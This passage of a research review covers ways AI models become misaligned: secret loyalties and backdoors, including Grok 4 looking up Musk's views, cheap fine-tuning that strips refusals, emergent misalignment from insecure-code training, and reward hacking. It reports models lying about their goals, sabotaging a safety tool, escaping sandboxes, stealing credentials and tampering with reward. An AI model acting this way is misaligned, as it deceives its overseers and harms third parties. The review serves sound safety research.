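A loyalty that rarely activates could survive later training in the same way as a backdoor, because the training would seldom trigger it. One that is always active would influence answers during training, and the developer's algorithm could penalise those answers. For that loyalty to survive, the model would have to behave well during training and wait until afterwards to act on it. Banerjee's claim is therefore most convincing for loyalties without a trigger.

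Clean data may sometimes help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers had a teacher model write lists of numbers. They instructed the teacher to answer in German when the user was called Michael, but gave it no such instruction for other users. A student model trained only on Michael's lists still answered in English. A student trained on both Michael's lists and the other users' clean lists answered in German when a prompt contained the name Michael, and in English otherwise. The clean lists may have helped by giving the model a contrast, as Lamerton and Roger's counterexamples did. But the researchers mixed the two sets in a single training run, so the result does not show that a planted behaviour would survive later clean training.

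If Banerjee is right about both generalisation and timing, the attacker's two problems make each other worse. A model that resists correction by its developer may also resist correction by the attacker, who would be unable to fix any mistake in the planted goal. The attacker could try to make the model accept changes from the principal alone, but the model would then need a reliable way to recognise the principal, and a defender might impersonate the principal.

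### Grok 4 and the word "intentionally"

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contentious questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) describes a test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, in which 54 of the 64 citations for a question about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. The model searched Musk's posts on the social network X, and its displayed reasoning included checking whether his views could guide the answer. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model did not look up his views when asked about the best type of mango.

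The system prompt, the standing text that xAI gives Grok, did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that nobody had intended Grok to search for Musk's views. He thought it did so when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and compared the arguments on both sides.

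xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, and then looks for what xAI or Musk has said so that it can align itself with the company. The company had already called this the wrong policy for a truth-seeking AI and promised to fix the underlying model. It also added an instruction to the prompt that responses must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

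The explanation is plausible and fits Willison's test with the two wordings, but it comes from xAI, which has the most reason to deny having done this on purpose. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* points out that xAI had not published a system card, the technical account that AI companies usually release with a new model. A clean prompt also does not rule out a cause in training, since the model might have reasoned the same way if someone at xAI had deliberately rewarded agreement with Musk.

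Grok comes fairly close to the definition of a secret loyalty if the loyalty doesn't have to be intended. It is still not a clear example, because repeating a person's views is different from advancing that person's interests, and anyone who opened the model's reasoning could see its searches. If intention is required, Grok does not qualify unless somebody at xAI wanted the behaviour.

Whether a loyalty was intended makes no difference to a user who receives a slanted answer, but it matters once the loyalty is discovered. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an executive who benefits from an accidental loyalty is more likely to report it and support a correction, because the loyalty isn't part of an attempt to seize power. But if accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones are easier to pass off as accidents. Finding that a model favours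 its maker's chief executive would then be weak evidence of wrongdoing by the chief executive, unless the loyalty seemed designed to escape notice.

The definition is harder to apply when an executive discovers that a model has an accidental loyalty and secretly leaves it in place. Nobody gave the model that loyalty on purpose, but from then on the model serves a hidden party because the executive wants it to.

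## Fine-tuning that removes safeguards

Unlike a secretly loyal model, the model in case C serves the person who uses it. It is also much easier to make, since ten examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals, whereas Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 training conversations to plant a secret loyalty.

### Why a little training undoes so much

Training a model to refuse certain requests leaves most of its knowledge from pretraining in the weights, including anything dangerous. Anyone who removes the refusals can therefore use that knowledge.

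The refusals are also shallow, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model that starts by declining usually continues to decline, but if it starts by agreeing, little in its training stops it from giving the full answer. When the researchers made a model without safety training begin its answers with a few words of refusal, it became about as safe as one with it. A few training examples that begin cooperatively can undo the change that safety training made to those first tokens.

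*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises findings that refusal depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons and that a single pattern in the model's internal activity can control refusal. Suppressing that pattern removes refusals without any training examples. The paper also summarises a theoretical argument that further training most easily undoes what a model learned from its smallest datasets. Safety data are tiny compared with pretraining data, so fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards its pretraining behaviour.

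Backdoors often survive further training, probably because developers rarely know the trigger. Someone removing refusals, however, knows which requests the model refuses and can train it to answer them.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two now-obsolete models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

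| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
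| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose screening stopped none of these attacks. For the obedience examples, the table gives the highest figure from several training lengths.

Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that people use to make models more helpful. Training on them weakened the safeguards of both models, though much less than training on harmful examples did. Qi and colleagues suggest that this training may have undone some of the models' earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Either way, a company could weaken its model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose operator trusts the original safety training and doesn't check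 whether it still works after fine-tuning.

In further experiments, adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The researchers also trained a model with a backdoor. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% of those containing a trigger, so a provider that tested it without the trigger could easily have approved it.

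### Newer models

Safeguards are no harder to remove from later open-weight models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 of these models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and came mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

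Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack, and the ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The limit on lost ability matters because a badly damaged model may agree to every request but be of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, one attack reduced Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. Once again, training on harmless data weakened safeguards.

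The larger model was no more resistant either. In a smaller set of tests, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Commercial fine-tuning services have more defences available, and *Surgery* (2026) assigns the provider full responsibility for safety. The provider can screen the customer's data, add safety examples to it, test the fine-tuned model and filter its answers. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past all four defences. It also covers experiments on leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which data containing a very small proportion of harmful examples passed the screening and made nearly all the models almost completely compliant with harmful requests.

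OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) says that the platform stopped accepting new users in May 2026. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice reproduced in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI's reasons may be unrelated to safety. Existing fine-tuned models, including any undetected models whose safeguards were removed, will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

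### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it needs to know beforehand what other people could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, before releasing it. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch.

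The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests did not drop.

They then tried to make the model more capable in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking exercises.

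They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, but on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

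The extra training made almost no measurable difference on the cybersecurity exercises. The original model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase publicly available biological capabilities but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model stayed below "High" in both fields. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

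This is a much better test than checking how often the released version refuses, but the researchers acknowledge its limits. Their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

Using existing models as the benchmark is a larger problem. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of them could reach a dangerous level without any one looking like a big step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute risk. Their result applies to a model from August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

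### Can an obedient model be misaligned?

A model whose safeguards have been removed mainly endangers third parties, such as the people its user wants to defraud, whereas the poisoned coding assistant in case A and the disloyal adviser in case B harm the people they appear to serve. This difference affects who has a reason to look for the problem. The ministry in case B would want its adviser inspected, but the fraudster in case C already knows what the model does and wants it to behave that way.

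The division isn't perfect, because some refusals protect users from themselves. A model stripped of its safeguards harms a suicidal user if it gives them dangerous information. But it is doing what the user asked, and it need not be hostile to them, unlike the model in case D.

Whether a model stripped of its safeguards counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions it is judged against. The stripped model in case C is misaligned with its developer but aligned with the operator who stripped it. When OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that didn't refuse, for its own tests, that version behaved as its developer intended. An outsider's copy could behave identically and still count as misaligned with OpenAI.

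An operator can also accidentally remove a model's safeguards, as with the school chatbot that Qi and colleagues imagine. That chatbot is misaligned with the company that runs it, even though it obeys the students.

If alignment means alignment with the user, a fully obedient model is aligned almost by definition, at least with the user's requests. It may still fail to serve the user's deeper interests.

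For the victims and for society, the model is misaligned in the sense that it will readily do things they have good reason to oppose. However, it has no aim of its own that conflicts with theirs. It would help a victim write a complaint to the police just as readily as it helped the fraudster write the email. By this standard, the model's fault is that it will help anyone, which is different from the adviser's preference for a foreign state.

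If misalignment means departing from the intentions of those entitled to direct the system, then whether a model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards is misaligned depends largely on whether the developer keeps that entitlement after publishing the weights. A licence that bans harmful uses might preserve the entitlement legally, but the developer would have no practical way to direct someone else's copy.

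### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers want refusals to survive further training. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates fine-tuning on harmful data during safety training and adjusts the model's weights to make this attack less effective. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, leaving it unable to produce a useful answer.

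Neither has worked well against a determined attacker. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the best-performing defended model used a rehearsal method called TAR, which reduced Llama 3 8B's worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the model's score on the knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18% before any attack, with about 8 points of that fall due to answers in the wrong format. The researchers also built their own versions of seven defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

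Some defences did help against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful to a company that controls its customers' training, or to an operator worried about losing safeguards by accident, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train for longer.

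Developers of defences have also tended to overestimate them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that some defences assume an attacker must retrain the model, so they overlook attacks that involve no training.

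### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents for removal, and in some versions they then used a classifier to keep the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably affect the models' other abilities.

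The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still did poorly on questions about it after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which were applied after pretraining.

The researchers themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet measured how much a more dangerous dataset would cost or how well it would work.

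Filtering also does little if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The model may not help such an attacker much, because they have already found the information.

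Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The advantage grew with model size. The filtered models were also ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

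Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This is evidence against the worry that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

Results from models that companies have released are more modest. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's ability in biology. The remaining text may have been enough for the model to learn the subject.

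Moonshot, a Chinese company, went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model introduced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. The comparison doesn't show how quickly further training could restore the lost ability.

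Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because much of it relies on ordinary programming skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between precise scientific facts, which may appear in only a few documents, and tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

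Filtering therefore leaves a stripped model just as willing to help but less able to in certain fields. That could matter a great deal for biological weapons, but it would hardly affect the fraudster in case C, who mainly needs persuasive writing. A developer cannot filter out the ability to write persuasively from a model meant to write well.

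## Narrow harmful training that makes a model broadly misaligned

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, the effect in case D, by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 conference talk, Betley, Tan and colleagues say they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code for a study of whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No".

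### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) gives the fullest account. The training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention one. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the machine permission to change the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of tests on new programming requests.

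The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. They sampled many answers to each. A second copy of GPT-4o acted as judge and gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. The misalignment rate is

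(answers with coherence above 50 and alignment below 30) ÷ (answers with coherence above 50).

The rate was 20% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take. It also did worse on tests of truthfulness and of ethical conduct in text-based games.

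The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. More training examples strengthened it, but repeating the same examples did not. Betley and colleagues could not reproduce it by putting insecure code in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

A model trained this way usually still refuses openly harmful requests, unlike the model in case C, which helps with fraud when asked but doesn't suggest it to a bored user.

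### What each control isolates

A control here is a second model that the researchers trained the same way except for one feature of the data. If the hostility disappears, that feature was probably necessary for it.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Result on the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Same requests, sound code | No broad misalignment |
| Code for teaching | Same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a class | No broad misalignment |
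| Jailbroken model | Training to comply with harmful requests | Complies, but not broadly misaligned |
| Number sequences | Lists of numbers instead of code | Misaligned, mostly when the question resembles the training data |
| Trigger | Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

The secure-code control rules out fine-tuning on programming as the cause of the broad misalignment, and the jailbroken model shows that losing refusals is not enough to produce it. The teaching version is the most informative because it keeps the main experiment's answers and changes only the request, which gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing flawed code. Betley and colleagues concluded that a model becomes misaligned because of the intent its training examples imply, not just their content.

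Later work weakened the teaching result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The innocent reason in the training data therefore greatly reduced the spread of misalignment, but GPT-4.1 was still sometimes misaligned in contexts that resembled that data.

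Training on number sequences also caused misalignment, so the effect doesn't depend on code. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and deleted the instruction before using the 14,927 lists as training data. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so they were less neutral than the lists in the subliminal-learning experiments. Lists from a model with no such instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment.

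The format of the question also matters for models fine-tuned on code. Dubiński and colleagues report that the share of misaligned answers from the insecure-code GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked programming.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) made a version with a trigger by combining 6,000 insecure examples that contained the trigger with 6,000 secure ones that did not. The secure examples served the same purpose as Lamerton and Roger's counterexamples. An attacker could use such a dataset to hide broad hostility behind a backdoor.

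### Why the harm spreads

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, since the pretraining text includes novels, transcripts and arguments. Characters who deliberately give bad help tend to be bad in other ways. If fine-tuning makes the model more like such a character, the model becomes more likely to write insecure code, which the training rewards, and also more likely to say everything else the character would say.

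In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that the effect extends beyond code. They generated bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these datasets made it broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

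They also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned even though its training used only scores, not examples written by a misbehaving model. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy".

The researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Of the 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They then strengthened or weakened each one while the model was answering, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment.

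The most influential of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples from a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, so the feature can cause the behaviour. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, which means their behaviour depended at least partly on it. The reduction was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code and smaller for the one trained on bad legal advice.

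The toxic persona may not be the only cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature linked to explanation and advice became much less active in misaligned models, and that strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1%. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the helpful assistant persona as well as strengthen the toxic one. Steering is also crude, and OpenAI notes that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or ended them abruptly.

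Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found a persona direction with a causal role in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen base model, which had no post-training. Its answers were misaligned 58.2% of the time when labels in the prompt presented it as an assistant talking to a user, and 5.6% of the time when they presented it as a second user. The effect therefore doesn't require safety training, but it depends heavily on the role the model takes on.

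#### Why training does not stop at the narrow task

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why this doesn't happen. They succeeded in training narrowly harmful models by adding a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = H(θ) + βK(θ)

H(θ) is the model's error on the harmful examples. K(θ) measures how far its answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier update on the same project, reports that models trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally.

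This proves that a narrow solution exists. The researchers then compared it with the general solution, in which the model is harmful on every subject. The general solution reached a lower loss and changed less when disturbed. Ordinary fine-tuning includes only H, so nothing pushes the model toward the narrow solution, and these advantages push it somewhat toward the general one.

Oddly, a model that is harmful about everything is better at giving bad medical advice than one that is harmful only about medicine. In the online discussion of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, one reply suggests that this is because the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss when it fails. The loss is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so it is 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 but 6.9 at 0.001, and a few unrecognised medical questions could outweigh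 many small gains. A model that is always harmful never makes this mistake. The explanation is plausible, but it is only a suggestion.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, which controls how fast the weights change during training. They found no strong run that fitted the harmful data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training also partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The pattern of the spread therefore seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the new data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) pursues the same idea by examining whether the spread is unexpected from the base model's perspective.

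### Learning to cheat, with no attacker

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that broad misalignment can begin with cheating in training. This is the main evidence that case E can happen in something like a company's own training process. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design:

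1. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents such as invented news articles.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those cheats worked. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without doing what the developer intended.
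3. They tested it on unrelated matters.

The tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. In one sample of its private reasoning, it said its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then wrote a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

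Nobody had trained the model to lie or sabotage research. It was rewarded for its programming, and the lying and sabotage followed from how it learned to earn those rewards. But the set-up encouraged cheating, as in Jose and Stastny's experiment, so the study does not show how often this happens.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. Their models usually learned to cheat but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In the four successful runs that used synthetic documents, the average misalignment rate across six tests was 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this came from one test, similar to Jose and Stastny's, that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. Rates were 15% to 65% on that test, compared with 2.1% to 3.5% on Betley and colleagues' questions.

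Some of the increase may not have come from cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began. The smaller model from the open-source Olmo family also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, learned to cheat but its misalignment went down.

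Anthropic has since produced a much stronger result by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that its researchers knew could be cheated (Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, August 2026). In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It did so even after describing the targets as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

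Without an obvious grader, the same model looked aligned. The researchers found no sign that its goals included preserving itself, sabotaging research or earning rewards beyond the current task. They based some of the simulations on real incidents from 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems, and tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor in those incidents. The hypothesis is reasonable, but reproducing an incident in a simulation cannot establish what caused it.

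This model differs a lot from the one in case D. The insecure-code model gives hostile answers to casual questions and seems to gain nothing by it, while Anthropic's model does harm when that would raise its score and otherwise behaves well. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern. A model they trained to cheat on real programming problems showed 0% misalignment on their main test but became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

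### Inoculation prompting and retraining

Developers can try to prevent the spread by changing what the training examples imply. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with Spanish answers in capital letters, which teach a model both habits. If every training prompt also says "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

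They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model already predicts Spanish because the prompt calls for it, training has little error to correct, and the model's weights need not change in a way that would affect its responses to other prompts. The teaching control works similarly, since the request explains why the code is flawed.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. The instruction has to describe the behaviour, since one of similar length that only mentioned writing code for users had no effect. The method also worked against a backdoor when the instruction said that the assistant was evil if the prompt contained "an unusual token". The researchers did not need to know the trigger or which examples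 contained it.

Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic says it uses this method in training Claude. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating produced the most misaligned models. Misalignment may spread further in these models because a model that cheats after a warning also learns to disobey.

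Another remedy is to retrain the model on good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment from roughly 15% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

Both remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models on the eight questions in their ordinary form and then with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

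| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

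Diluting the bad data made the models look safe, but most of the misalignment remained. Retraining the models afterwards reduced it far more, although it was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. In Anthropic's study, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

An inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a prompt contains an odd formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests with that instruction. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it did so nearly every time that sentence was in the prompt and almost never otherwise. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often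 brought the persona back.

Differences in training may explain Anthropic's better results. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's, its misalignment rate with the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both features. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be hard to choose a good inoculation prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

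A developer who doesn't know what the bad data looked like will struggle to guess the cue. The result is much like a backdoor, but it can arise without anyone planning it.

### Objections to the evidence

Betley and colleagues tested for broad misalignment with only eight questions, which they chose themselves. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most later studies kept the same method, and that reported rates of misalignment change with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They therefore built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They exclude items on the subject a model was fine-tuned on, so that a model trained on bad medical advice is not counted as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

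They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets, most of which had a harmless version with the same prompts. The harmful data increased misalignment, and the harmless versions had almost no effect. The phenomenon therefore doesn't depend on the original eight questions. But models with nearly the same rate on those questions often behaved quite differently, so a figure such as 20% is of little use for predicting what a model will do. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the individual profiles are less certain than the overall result.

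**Incoherent answers.** Fine-tuning can damage a model, which may then say disturbing things by accident. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude such answers, but 50 out of 100 is lenient. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports results from fine-tuning models on harmless but unusual data. Training on odd aesthetic preferences led to 5.88% misaligned answers, and training on scatological preferences led to 4.52%. Another group had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. The judge also rejected almost a quarter of the answers from the model trained on aesthetic preferences as incoherent.

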